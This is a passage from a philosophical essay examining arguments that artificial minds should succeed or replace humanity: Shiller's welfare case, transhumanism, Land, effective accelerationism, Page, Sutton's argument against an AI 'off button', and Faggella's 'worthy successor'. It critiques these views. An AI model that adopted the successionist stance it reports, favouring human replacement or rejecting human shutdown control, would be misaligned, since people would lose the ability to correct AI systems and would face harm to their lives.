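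| None | 0 | 0 |

If the welfare of future beings counts for nothing, even a trivial loss to the living is enough to rule out replacement. If it counts fully and there are ten generations, the gain would offset a welfare loss of 300 per person, five times all the welfare in a living person's life. On these figures, simply adding up welfare would favour replacement even if it meant killing everyone on the island.

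Shiller wants to avoid such results. He says that his Future Beneficence Principle applies only when the sacrifice required of us is comparatively small, and infers that people would have to be able to die out in relative comfort. He thinks they could, since the last humans would have one another and their artificial progeny for company. But a sacrifice can be small compared with the gain and still be large. He also hopes for a "perpetual utopia", and almost any sacrifice would look small next to an endless gain. Living people therefore depend for protection on his refusal to justify force, which does not come from the principle.

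Doubts about whether the artificial creatures are conscious also change the calculation. If there is only a one-in-two chance that they feel anything, their expected welfare falls from 90 to 45, below the human 60. If the two populations were the same size, the islanders would need to be more than two-thirds confident that the creatures are conscious for replacement to raise expected welfare.

### Three objections that Shiller answers

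Some people think that imperfection makes lives better, because achievements mean little without obstacles. Shiller agrees that lives need obstacles, but finds it very unlikely that humans have just the right ones. We don't teach children to manage money badly so that they will enjoy financial security more later. If limits are valuable, designers could give artificial creatures the most valuable ones, including a fixed lifespan or a tendency to fail in love. A handicap that somebody chose for the creature might seem less worth overcoming than a natural one, but from the creature's point of view, both would be facts about the world that it did not choose.

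Another objection is that humans add to the diversity of the world, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller answers that artificial creatures could be far more varied than humans, whose bodies and goals are much alike, and that humans have badly damaged natural diversity. He also doubts that it is fair to create beings with worse lives for the sake of variety. He adds that if the human species is worth preserving for itself, a token number of people in small communities would be enough.

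That concession matters more than he suggests, because humans would not be extinct if small communities of them remained. Suppose that every couple had one child, so that each generation was about half the size of the last. After ten generations, 8 billion people would have become about 8 million. If consumption per head stayed the same, they would use 0.1 per cent of what people use now, and extinction would free only that remaining 0.1 per cent. Shiller's reasons therefore support a much smaller human population, but they do little to support extinction.

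The remaining objection is that technology could perfect human beings, which would make replacement unnecessary. Shiller replies that building good lives from scratch will probably be easier than repairing bodies that nobody designed for repair. Our traits come from complicated interactions between genes and surroundings, so removing one fault may create a worse one. Even perfected humans would need food, space and property, while artificial creatures might live on much less.

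### Suboptimal lives and expensive lives

Shiller's reply about perfected humans changes his argument. Before it, he objected that human lives are "quite suboptimal", a weak form of the welfare verdict that is hard to deny, since even a very happy life is suboptimal if a happier one is possible. In the reply, he would favour replacement even if human lives were as good as any, because humans use too many resources.

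We can measure the difference by changing the island example. Suppose the same resources could support either 1,000 humans at 60 each, a total of 60,000, or 3,000 artificial creatures at 90 each, a total of 270,000. Replacement now gains 210,000. If medicine then raised every human to 90, replacement would still gain 180,000. Six-sevenths of the gain would therefore remain even if human lives were as good as artificial ones, because the same resources support more artificial creatures.

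Whether artificial creatures would have better lives than humans depends on machines that nobody has built. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, discusses "super-beneficiaries", minds with a far greater capacity for welfare than any human. They might escape biological limits such as our tendency to get used to good fortune. The survey asked experts what share of all digital welfare, ten years after the first digital mind, would come from minds with over 1,000 times a typical human's capacity. Their views were divided.

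Counting numbers in this way also leads to a well-known problem. If more beings can make up for worse lives, 10,000 creatures at a welfare of 10 would be better than 1,000 humans at 60. Parfit called the general result the *repugnant conclusion*. Shiller avoids it by requiring the artificial lives to be significantly better than ours, but adding up welfare does not by itself justify that requirement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers would replace a worse-off person with a better-off one only when the exchange is one for one. That would block the repugnant conclusion, but it would also make efficiency irrelevant, and the argument would then give no reason to replace perfected humans.

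Human wickedness plays hardly any part in Shiller's argument. He does write that we are "aggressive, callous, and cruel to each other", which sounds like Dietrich. But his argument doesn't depend on that sentence, because people also fall ill, grow old, want what they can't have and die, which is enough to make their lives suboptimal. Without cruelty, the argument would lose one cause of human unhappiness and one respect in which artificial creatures might do better. Shiller never says that cruel people deserve to lose their place. Cruelty matters to his argument because it makes lives worse, as joint pain does.

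One of his footnotes confirms this. There he says that a stronger thesis is about as plausible, namely that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth and use the resources for artificial creatures, because wild animals lead "desperate and uncertain lives". Nobody thinks that a starving deer is wicked. (The footnote sits awkwardly with Shiller's reply about diversity, where he suggests that a large artificial population could use some of the Earth and let the rest return to nature.)

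The paper is therefore not misanthropic in the strict sense. People can also be interested in artificial successors without sharing Shiller's low estimate of human lives. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve them. They consider artificial successors only as a fallback in case we fail.

### Beings who may never exist

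Shiller ends by allowing that readers may treat his argument as a reductio, taking its unacceptable conclusion to show that one of its assumptions is false. He gives them three options. They can deny that we could create artificial minds or know that we had done so. He finds this reasonable but precarious, because a better understanding of minds might remove the doubt. They can say that something about humans is irreplaceable, though naturalness, the obvious candidate, seems arbitrary to him. Or they can hold that we owe little to future generations, which he calls an extreme view with few adherents.

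The last of these is stronger than he allows. Jan Narveson observed that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. If we decide not to build an artificial creature, we deprive no one of anything, because the creature never exists.

David Heyd and David Boonin accept the implication that many choices in non-identity cases are not wrong. Boonin attributes our discomfort with this to habit. In ordinary life, people who are badly off have usually been made worse off by someone, and he thinks we forget that this isn't true in Parfit's cases.

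Shiller's best reply is that his opponents have trouble explaining why some choices are wrong. The philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who agree, for $50,000, to conceive a child and hand it over as a slave. The child's life is worth living, and without the contract that child would not have existed. Anyone who says that only harm to particular people can make a choice wrong will struggle to say what the couple did wrong. Boonin's explanation doesn't help much, since people who understand the puzzle still condemn choices of this kind.

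But one can reject Heyd's and Boonin's conclusion without giving possible beings full weight. Jeff McMahan discusses a couple wondering whether to have a third child, who would be very happy but would burden the two they already have. The couple have to weigh the new child's happiness against the burden on the existing children. This corresponds to the middle rows of the table, where future beings count for something but the living count for more. Philosophers who hold such views have not said exactly how to balance the two reasons, and the answer in the island example could depend entirely on that.

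The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes weighting each being's well-being by how closely that being is connected, through shared history, projects and relationships, to the person or community making the choice. Trillions of generic AIs would then count for very little, however contented they were. This is a good answer to sudden replacement by strangers, but a weaker one to Shiller's gradual version, in which artificial children might grow up in human families and carry on their parents' work. Hendrycks himself says that new minds come to matter to us by being integrated in such ways.

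Denying that possible beings have any claims would defeat Shiller's case for replacing humanity, but it raises a further difficulty, because the human children of the next century are also merely possible. If an unbuilt machine loses nothing by not existing, neither does an unconceived child, so nobody could argue that we owe it to our descendants to have any. Whether humanity continued would depend on the wishes of living people, many of whom want grandchildren.

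## Transhumanism and the verdict on the human condition

Dietrich and Shiller ask humans to make way for something better. Transhumanists usually make people a more attractive offer of longer lives, sharper minds and less pain. The Transhumanist Declaration, which about 20 scientists and writers issued in 1998, starts from the premise that "humanity's potential is still mostly unrealized", as the critic Adam Kirsch reports in *The End Is Only the Beginning* (The American Scholar). Kidd argues that much of the movement is misanthropic at its core, even though this premise sounds like praise.

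### Kidd's argument

In his Daily Philosophy essay, Kidd attributes to transhumanists a line of thought that they share with many misanthropes:

1. The moral condition of humankind is dreadful. Hatred, greed and delusion run through human life, along with cruelty, arrogance and self-deception.
2. These failings come from the kind of creature we are. Bodily appetites and fears make us covetous and cowardly, poor reasoning hides the consequences of our actions, and our primate inheritance makes us tribal.
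3. No activism, political reform or philosophical teaching could remove them.
4. The morally best world therefore contains no humans, though it may contain beings who descend from us.

The transhumanists Kidd describes think that people are "constitutively incapable" of living virtuously. This verdict is harsher than his definition of misanthropy requires, which allows for reform.

Kidd makes his claim cautiously, noting that the movement contains many conflicting visions and that its members seldom dwell on human vice, preferring to talk of "upgrades" and "liberation". But his evidence that they accept the moral verdict is thin. It includes the Reddit remark about apes, a quoted hope of creating people "smarter and more virtuous" than we are, and a description of "critical post-humanist" projects, a term that usually refers to a school of thought in the humanities rather than to transhumanists.

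The Declaration suggests a different motive. It proposes to overcome ageing, cognitive shortcomings, involuntary suffering and "our confinement to planet Earth", none of which is a vice. A plan doesn't depend on the moral verdict if it would still have a point in a world where everyone was morally perfect. People in that world would still want a cure for dementia. Most of what the Declaration proposes therefore rests on a mild version of the welfare verdict, that human lives could go much better than they do.

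### Two revolts against humanity

Kirsch's book *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023) pairs transhumanism with what he calls Anthropocene antihumanism, which accepts or welcomes the end of humanity because of the damage people do to nature. In *The American Scholar*, he compares humanity to a climber on a crumbling ledge. Both groups think that human nature is too limited to get us to safety and that *Homo sapiens* will disappear, but transhumanists expect us to become something else as we climb, whereas antihumanists expect us to fall.

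The political theorist Charles T. Rubin called the two visions "two sides of the same coin" in 1994, before Kirsch's book paired them. But in his review of the book, *Humanity Does Not Strike Back* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Rubin rejects Kirsch's suggestion that both express a high ideal of self-sacrifice. He objects that transhumanists mainly sell individual choice, with immortality and new sexual pleasures among the attractions.

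Rubin's objection also counts against treating Kirsch's antihumanists and transhumanists as having the same opinion of people. The two groups foresee a similar ending but start from nearly opposite views of humanity. The antihumanists hold that our destructiveness makes us less deserving of existence than animals, plants or even rocks. The transhumanists admire the human ability to explore and change, and like to quote the Renaissance philosopher Pico della Mirandola, who imagined God telling man to be the "free and proud shaper" of his own being.

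### Bad, limited, or capable of more

Of the best-known books in this debate, Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu's *Unfit for the Future* (2012) comes closest to Kidd's description. They argue that our moral dispositions evolved in small groups with simple tools. Members of such groups needed to care about relatives, neighbours and the near future, but had little reason to care about strangers or later centuries. We also feel more responsible for what we do than for what we let happen, and hardly responsible for harms to which millions contribute. These habits worked tolerably in a village but could be catastrophic in a world with nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and a warming climate.

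Persson and Savulescu doubt that moral education alone will improve people fast enough. They recommend research into *moral bioenhancement*, the use of biomedical means to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, which Dietrich overlooked.

Their argument rests partly on the premise that humans are bad, but the part about weapons requires very few bad people. Suppose, hypothetically, that one person in a million would destroy the world if they could. That is 8,000 people in a population of 8 billion. If technology then gives the means to one person in a thousand, at random, about eight people will have both the wish and the ability. Any one of them could destroy the world, even though almost everyone in this example is harmless.

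The part about climate change does concern ordinary people, whose indifference to distant victims helps to cause the harm. But much of the harm comes from a mismatch between old dispositions and new powers, so the argument is as much a judgment of people's competence as of their morals. Persson and Savulescu also have a low estimate of humans but want to change us so that we can survive. They would need a further premise to conclude that we should be replaced.

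Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, went much further in *Mind Children* (1988), foreseeing a world in which our "own artificial progeny" have usurped the human race. Rubin quotes him at length in an earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* (The New Atlantis, 2003), including his complaint about having "very insistent drives" that take enormous effort to satisfy and never go away. Moravec is complaining about human limits, which even morally good people have, so his robots would have the same advantages over them as over everyone else.

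Moravec still has a low estimate of humanity, but his is the stepping-stone view. He admits that people who moved their minds into machines would have to discard parts of themselves to keep up with "evolving competitors", until each became "a completely changed being". He writes that the main benefit of the transfer is to "temporarily coddle the sensibility and sentimentality of individual humans". He thus treats people's wish to go on being themselves as a weakness to humour for a while. In a 1989 article that Truthdig quotes, he "cheerfully concludes" that humanity has no more than a hundred years left, and suggests ways to hasten its end.

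Rubin replies that Moravec cannot know that the robots' world would be better. Our lemur-like ancestor could not have imagined a good human life, and Rubin thinks we probably have more in common with that ancestor than the robots would have with us. If the robots kept none of our desires, what looks good to us about their lives might not matter to them. This makes it hard to say by whose standard the change would be an improvement, though it doesn't show that their world would be worse.

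Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, argued in a 1994 *Scientific American* essay that robots would inherit the Earth and that they would be our children. His premise, too, is that humans are limited. He cites an estimate that people store no more than about two bits of new information per second. At 12 hours a day for 100 years, that comes to roughly 3 billion bits, less than a compact disc holds.

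Minsky also reports asking several audiences about much longer lives. At least three-quarters of them seemed to think human lives were already long enough, and some worried that 500 years would be boring. His scientist friends didn't share that worry, because they had so many problems they still wanted to solve. On this evidence, Minsky, for all his enthusiasm about robots, had a higher opinion of being alive than most of his listeners did. He ends on a version of the stepping-stone view, saying that our job is to make sure evolution's long work does not go to waste, but the heirs he has in mind might be ourselves, with replacement parts for our brains.

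The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up" (2006) has a different tone. In a passage that The American Scholar quotes, Bostrom invites the reader to imagine turning 170. You feel stronger than ever, each day is a joy, and you listen to music "that is to Mozart what Mozart is to bad Muzak". His premise is that we could be better still. Health, joy and music are human goods, and he wants more of them than a human body can provide. The comparison ranks Mozart far below this future music, but someone can hope for better music than Mozart's and still think his work was worth doing.

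Max More, another leading transhumanist, is less positive about what we are now. He wrote in 2013 that human nature is not perfect and has no "claim on our allegiance". This is a remark about human nature rather than human beings, and a person can accept it and still owe people a good deal, as a doctor does when treating a patient's short sight.

### Improving people and replacing them

Transhumanists can reply to Kidd that wanting to improve something does not imply contempt for it. For example, paying for a daughter's violin lessons is not evidence that her parents despise her playing.

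The reply works best when living people choose changes for themselves. In a 2001 essay, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg defended a right to modify oneself, deriving it from the control people already have over their bodies. The same right protects disabled people who refuse corrective surgery. It makes the individual's judgement decisive, which would be an odd principle for a misanthrope to support. The person also survives the change and can enjoy it.

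Improvement need not be voluntary, however. Persson and Savulescu suggested in 2008 that safe moral enhancement should be obligatory, because the people who most need it are the least likely to want it. John Harris objected that doing right is a virtue only if people are free to do wrong. Persson and Savulescu can answer that kind people are no less free than cruel ones. But compulsory treatment for everyone still implies a low opinion of people's judgement, even if it doesn't eliminate anyone.

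The reply is much weaker when applied to replacement. Parents who exchanged their daughter for a better violinist could not say they had improved her. The exchange might be defensible on other grounds, such as Shiller's claims about welfare, but it would lack the ordinary connection between wanting something to be better and caring about it.

It is hard to say whether uploading, or copying a mind into a computer, would count as enhancing a person. Moravec held that a person is a pattern, and that if the pattern survives, so does the person: "The rest is jelly." If he was right, uploading is a drastic enhancement. Torres argues that it is not an enhancement, because two copies of a program can run at once. If one copy were in France and the other in China, and both were you, you would be in two places at once, and if one of them died, you would be both alive and dead. The philosopher Massimo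 Pigliucci calls uploading a technologically sophisticated form of suicide.

A defender of uploading could concede that the copy is not strictly you but argue, following Derek Parfit, that identity matters less than the continuation of your memories, character and plans. Transhumanists disagree about uploading. The investor Peter Thiel wants people to be able to transform their whole bodies, but says of uploading, "I'd rather have my body." If Pigliucci is right, people who volunteer to be enhanced could instead be replaced, even if nobody involved thought badly of them.

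Gradual change across generations is another borderline case. If each generation altered its children a little, *Homo sapiens* might eventually disappear without anyone being killed or displaced. A contributor to *unpicking extinction*, a discussion on LessWrong, sees nothing particularly bad in this, but would not accept murderers as worthy successors even if they were enhanced humans. On this view, what happens to people during the change matters far more than whether their descendants are still called *Homo sapiens*.

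### Torres's charge against the whole movement

Torres (2026) thinks such distinctions conceal how much transhumanists and AI successionists agree. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres argues that the phrase makes one faction look like the whole problem. Successionists want to build separate AIs to displace us. Many others in Silicon Valley reject that but want posthumans who are "extensions of us", and Torres calls them pro-extinctionist too.

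Torres is a party to this dispute. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) describes spending ten years as an active member of what they now call the TESCREAL movement, a label for seven overlapping ideologies that include transhumanism and effective altruism. They have since become one of its fiercest critics.

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, points out that Bostrom has defined "humanity" as "Earth-originating intelligent life". On that definition, humanity could count as surviving even if an AI killed every human being. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill also use "human" to cover descendants of comparable moral status, including non-biological ones. Someone can therefore campaign against human extinction without minding whether our species survives. This warning is fair whatever one thinks of Torres's other claims.

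Not everyone who uses the broad definition is a pro-extinctionist, though, since a person can want posthumans to exist without wanting humans to go extinct. In the same paper, Torres lists transhumanism among the views on which extinction would be a great loss, but adds in a footnote that one might classify some versions as pro-extinctionist.

The newer article tries to close this gap. Torres grants that someone could want posthumans and ordinary humans to live side by side, which they call the *coexistence view*, as opposed to the *replacement view*. But Torres finds coexistence "totally implausible". They argue that ordinary humans would be useless to posthumans and would use up resources that posthumans could put to better use, so our species would soon die out.

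That is a prediction, and people who disbelieve it do not favour the result. Torres cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who writes that digital minds might someday help humanity transcend its physical limits and that they carry risks. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should die out. Sam Altman of OpenAI has signed up to have his brain preserved for uploading, which is evidence that he wants to go on living.

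The prediction is also open to doubt. Torres's posthumans would collect the energy of whole stars, and Earth intercepts only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so they would lose almost nothing by sparing it. That would not protect us from beings who didn't care about us. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued this about misaligned AI, using the comparison that billionaires don't hand out small sums just because they would never miss them. But posthumans who were "extensions of us" might have unenhanced parents and friends, and reasons to care about us that an alien machine would lack.

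Torres has better evidence in some individual cases. They quote Yudkowsky asking whether we are "kind of too sad in some ways" to keep around, which does express a verdict on human welfare. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software, so the remark states the stepping-stone view very plainly. The post doesn't quite say that machines should replace us, although many readers took it that way. A real bootloader stays on the machine, so the metaphor doesn't necessarily imply replacement.

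In the same article, Torres stretches the label "pro-extinctionist" to cover the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander wants scientists to have the time and resources to make superintelligent AI safe, and thinks that banning it forever would condemn us to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Yet as Torres describes the plan Alexander supports, AIs would build a utopia for people and transform "those who want to be transformed", so even if the plan is bad, it still includes humans.

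Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* gives a more general answer to Torres. It responds to the charge that these movements amount to a religion by saying that atheists have long looked for meaning in improving this world, and that there is nothing especially sinister about doing so. It also objects that Torres relies heavily on the movements' fondness for wild thought experiments. Both points help answer the accusation of fanaticism, but they don't explain how ordinary people would fare among much more powerful neighbours.

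Transhumanists who favour coexistence still owe that explanation. The Declaration supports "wide personal choice", which should include the choice to remain as we are. Today nearly every voter, judge and soldier is an unenhanced human, so that choice is easy to protect. It would be harder to protect if the people who made it became a small minority, less intelligent than their neighbours and living on land those neighbours could use.

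## Cosmic evolution: accelerationists and the "worthy successor"

Transhumanists who favour coexistence still have to explain how ordinary people would fare beside much abler neighbours. Some technologists don't try, because they see no need for the future to contain ordinary people. In their account, lifeless matter gives rise to life, life gives rise to intelligence, and human intelligence builds machines that carry the process further. Several of them are proud of humanity, which they see as one stage in this process. They seldom complain of human cruelty, as Dietrich does, or argue that human lives go badly, as Shiller does.

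This is the stepping-stone view on a cosmic scale. The story may well be true so far, but a new stage doesn't have to end the one before it. Bacteria appeared billions of years before animals and are still abundant.

### Capital as an alien intelligence

The British philosopher Nick Land, who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, told the bleakest version of this story. In *Machinic Desire* (1993), he described the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that has to assemble itself from the resources of its enemy, humanity. A year later, in *Meltdown*, he wrote that "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future."

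Land's idea builds on ordinary market competition. A firm that automates its factory can cut its prices, sell more and buy more machines. Its rivals have to do the same or close. Money keeps flowing to whatever makes production faster and cleverer, even if nobody intends the overall result. Land treats this feedback loop as a kind of intelligence, and people as parts it uses while they are useful.

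Land's argument doesn't depend on a moral judgment of humankind, since even morally perfect people who owned competing factories would face the same pressure. A socialist or an AI safety researcher could accept his description and treat it as a warning, but Land sides with the process. He later argued that a mind devoted to improving its own intelligence will outcompete a mind with any other goal, which would make concern for people a handicap. Even if that prediction is correct, it doesn't show that the winning mind is better.

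The prediction is also too simple. The pressure Land describes is real, but people have sometimes restrained it. Mill owners in nineteenth-century Britain employed young children because their labor was cheap, until Parliament limited the practice.

### The will of the universe

Effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", is a much more cheerful movement that began on Twitter in 2022. Its founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posts as Based Beff Jezos. Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, credit Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, and then give it a basis in physics. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

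1. The laws of physics favour arrangements of matter that capture more energy and turn it into entropy, or disorder.
2. Life is such an arrangement, and intelligence helps living things find more energy.
3. Companies, states and markets are larger organisms of the same kind.
4. The universe is therefore biased towards "greater and smarter civilizations".
5. People should follow this "will of the universe" and speed the process up.

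The physics in the first step is real, but it doesn't support the argument. Verdon and his co-author rely on results that compare how likely a process is with how likely its exact reverse is. In the simplest case, a process that releases heat Q into surroundings at temperature T is e^(Q/kT) times as likely as its reverse, where k is Boltzmann's constant. When Q is ten times kT, the process is about 22,000 times as likely. This is why we never see a candle un-burn. But it doesn't determine whether the candle will keep burning or somebody will blow it out, because both are ordinary forward processes.

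The authors also cite the physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter can adapt to a source of energy. That work may help to explain how life began, but this would not establish a cosmic preference for intelligence. The Sun gives off roughly twenty trillion times as much energy as humanity uses, so if the purpose of the universe were to turn energy into entropy, stars would serve it better than any civilisation.

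They also borrow Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection to support their case for free markets. According to the theorem, a population adapts faster when its members vary more in fitness. Suppose that two strains of bacteria are equally common, and that each bacterium leaves an average of 1 descendant in one strain and 1.2 in the other, so average fitness is 1.1. After one generation, the fitter strain makes up about 54.5 per cent of the population, and average fitness rises to about 1.109. If every bacterium had left 1.1 descendants, average fitness would have stayed at 1.1.

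Variation does speed up adaptation, but "fitness" here only means leaving descendants. When many strains of bacteria compete in a hospital, the survivors soon become very well adapted, which can harm patients. The accelerationists have a better argument for markets, that planners know too little about a complicated society to control it well. This argument is serious and doesn't depend on thermodynamics. But it also makes it hard to be confident that speeding everything up will turn out well, since the accelerationists don't know much more than the planners.

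Even if the universe did have a direction, people would need a reason to follow it. A reader made this point in a comment on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Suppose your mother has cancer, and her doctor refuses to treat it because, he says, the universe wills that she die and return her nutrients to the soil. His explanation of how nitrogen moves through ecosystems may be correct, but it isn't a reason to let her die.

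Verdon could answer that a living woman uses more energy than a dead one, so keeping her alive would fit the direction in which the universe evolves. But his reason for treating her would then be her energy use. If a data centre could make better use of the same electricity, by the same reasoning the electricity should go to the data centre.

### What e/acc's founders wrote about humans

Critics of e/acc often quote a much harsher sentence: "We have no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure." Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) takes it from a Business Insider report about a website that promotes e/acc. The sentence does not appear in the 2022 post, which says that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life".

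Someone can be devoted to a friend without any allegiance to carbon, and would go on caring about her if her mind somehow moved to a computer. But a person with no affinity for humans or human minds would not care about her in either form.

The 2022 post is still not reassuring, because it describes "parts of e/acc", including Beff himself, as post-humanists. They think that consciousness will have to move to non-biological materials to reach the stars, and that staying attached to the human form would be "overly restrictive/suboptimal". They predict that future people will regard such attachment as we regard the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth.

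That comparison should be less worrying than they make it sound. When astronomers showed that the Earth was not at the centre of the universe, nobody concluded that it was dispensable. Likewise, the child in Dietrich's Copernican turn still matters after she learns that others matter too.

### Accelerating for people's sake

Many accelerationists want faster progress because they think it will help people. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen named e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", but his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) gives a different reason for speed from theirs. He argues that slowing AI down will cause deaths that AI would have prevented, and calls such deaths "a form of murder". This argument makes sense only if human lives matter a great deal, so any deaths caused by AI must also count against AI.

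The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* also presents accelerationism sympathetically, as an overdue corrective to years of gloom in Silicon Valley. A woman whose son has an incurable disease might support the movement for the same reason, without having thought about thermodynamics.

People with opposite views of humanity can therefore want the same policy for now. They would disagree if AI stopped being good for people, because Andreessen would then have a reason to slow down and someone who follows the will of the universe would not.

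This makes it risky to infer somebody's view of humanity from a slogan. In *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Vox's Sigal Samuel describes several technology leaders as having embraced e/acc, including Garry Tan and Sam Altman. Tan, who heads the start-up investor Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's company. Altman told Verdon in a post that "you cannot outaccelerate me". These are signs of sympathy, but they don't show that either man would accept a world without people.

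### Larry Page and the word "speciesist"

In 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page fell out with Elon Musk over whether it would matter if machines took over. At Musk's 44th birthday party, Page called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life, according to the Business Insider report that Alexander quotes. Musk replied that he was pro-human. In Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the physicist Max Tegmark recalls Page arguing that digital life was "the natural and desirable next step" in "cosmic evolution".

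Musk told the story again in a December 2026 interview with Tablet magazine, which Huxiu published in Chinese translation as *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). In this version, Musk said humans must still exist in the future, alongside any machine consciousness. Page accused him of speciesism, and Musk asked which team Page was on. Musk says the exchange finally persuaded him to help found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google.

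These accounts come from Musk and Tegmark, and Page might describe his position differently. A "next step" could also join the previous steps without replacing them. But many successionists now use the word as Musk says Page used it, so we should ask what it can prove.

Opponents of speciesism hold that equal interests deserve equal consideration, whoever has them and however capable they are. Suppose some conscious machines could flourish only if 8 billion people died. Nearly all those people have a strong interest in staying alive, and under this principle that interest counts fully. The machines' interests count too, so it would also be wrong to torture them for fun.

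The case against speciesism began as a defence of the less able. Ryder and Singer objected to how humans treat animals, which people often excuse by saying that humans are cleverer. If greater ability gave a being a better claim to the world, humans could treat pigs however they liked. A successionist who accuses others of speciesism therefore uses a term from animal ethics but abandons the original reason for using it.

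Alexander tests the accusation with a thought experiment. An alien fleet is coming to kill everyone on Earth and take our resources. The aliens are more advanced than us and have hopes and dreams of their own. If humans could defeat them with a lucky trick, should they? Alexander bets that even Page would side with the humans. He then asks whether a Native American who didn't want English colonists to wipe out her people would have been a racist, and says this would be a very strange way to use the word. She could have objected without thinking her people superior, because they had a right to their lives and land.

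### "Inevitable" and "desirable"

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argues for succession more calmly than Land or Verdon. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gives four reasons to expect it: no government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world; researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works; they won't stop at the human level; and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

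The last of these is the least secure. Among humans, power doesn't reliably go to the most intelligent, and the physicists who designed the atomic bomb did not get to control it. Sutton could reply, perhaps rightly, that the gap between a physicist and a president is tiny compared with the gap between either and a superintelligence. But his conclusion is weaker than it first sounds, because he predicts succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans". That prediction would come true even if people improved their own minds and stayed in charge.

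People have debated whether more intelligent beings threaten less intelligent ones at all. Mohammad Rashidujjaman Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a 2023 discussion in Toronto at which Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas said that the historical record contains virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Our own species' record makes this hard to accept. People in New Zealand, for example, hunted the moa, a giant flightless bird, to extinction within a few centuries of arriving, presumably without any hostility toward it.

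The likelihood of an event doesn't determine how we should feel about it. In the abstract of *The future of AI*, a talk he gave at UCLA in February 2026, Sutton writes that AI can be seen as an "inevitable next big step" in the history of the universe, and concludes that people should welcome it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Courage is a sensible response to something unavoidable, but pride makes sense only if the thing is also good. A dying man may be brave about his death, but its inevitability gives him no reason to be proud of it or to hasten it.

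Sutton agrees that even an inevitable change can happen in very different ways. He tells Patel that succession could have good or bad outcomes and that people should try to make any change voluntary. But it is hard to see how succession could be both voluntary and inevitable for most people. If a few laboratories can bring it about, everyone else gets it whether they want it or not. Sutton observes that ordinary citizens already have little say over nuclear weapons or governments, which is true, but most people regard that as a problem.

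Sutton also warns that it is "kind of aggressive" for anyone to insist that the future must go their way, and that humans shouldn't feel entitled to it because they were here first. The warning applies at least as well to people who build successors. If humanity continues, later generations can still change their minds, but a takeover by machines might be permanent.

His own estimate of humanity is low but not harsh. He tells Patel that humanity "has not had a super good track record", though it may be the best thing there has been, and that he is open to change because the present situation is "pretty bad". Patel answers with the example of Russia in the 1900s, where the tsar was governing badly, but a Russian who wanted change would have been wise to ask what kind before supporting the Bolsheviks. A poor track record is a reason to look at alternatives, but not evidence that any particular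 one would be better.

### Machines as children

Sutton argues that AIs are our offspring, and he tells Patel that we can choose whether to regard them as part of humanity or as strangers. In a Wall Street Journal article excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asks whether parents would want a button that could turn their child off for doing the wrong thing. He thinks much of the discussion about controlling AI assumes that we would want one.

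Most parents would refuse to press the button. But they still raise their children, and they would want the police to stop a grown son who attacked people. Patel suggests a similar approach to AI. Parents shouldn't plan their children's careers, but they can teach them to be honest and to refuse to do harm. He also points out that kinship isn't enough to make people comfortable with their heirs, since nobody would happily hand the future to the Nazis just because they were human.

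The same journalist asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. He answered that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". Hardly anyone who fears extinction thinks there is. People who mourn a grandmother miss her conversation and company, and they would miss these just as much if she had been made of silicon. Sutton's answer also changes the subject from killing everyone to the value of DNA. Killing everyone would be terrible even if human DNA had no importance.

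Sutton may think such an outcome is very unlikely. At a conference in Shanghai in September 2025, he said that fear of AI was exaggerated and that some people and organisations stoked it for their own benefit, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). If he is right, we should worry less about a violent takeover, but we would still have no reason to welcome one.

### The symposium in New York

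Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants people to choose their successor with care. His podcast page for *Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games* describes the search for "posthuman intelligences that deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". He calls such an intelligence a *worthy successor*, one that would exceed humanity in ability and moral value. He says it must be conscious and have what he calls "autopoiesis", the capacity to keep developing and to generate new kinds of experience.

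These criteria are more demanding than anything in the 2022 e/acc post because they could rule out a machine. Faggella would not want to be succeeded by a powerful system that felt nothing, or by one that was happy but never did anything new.

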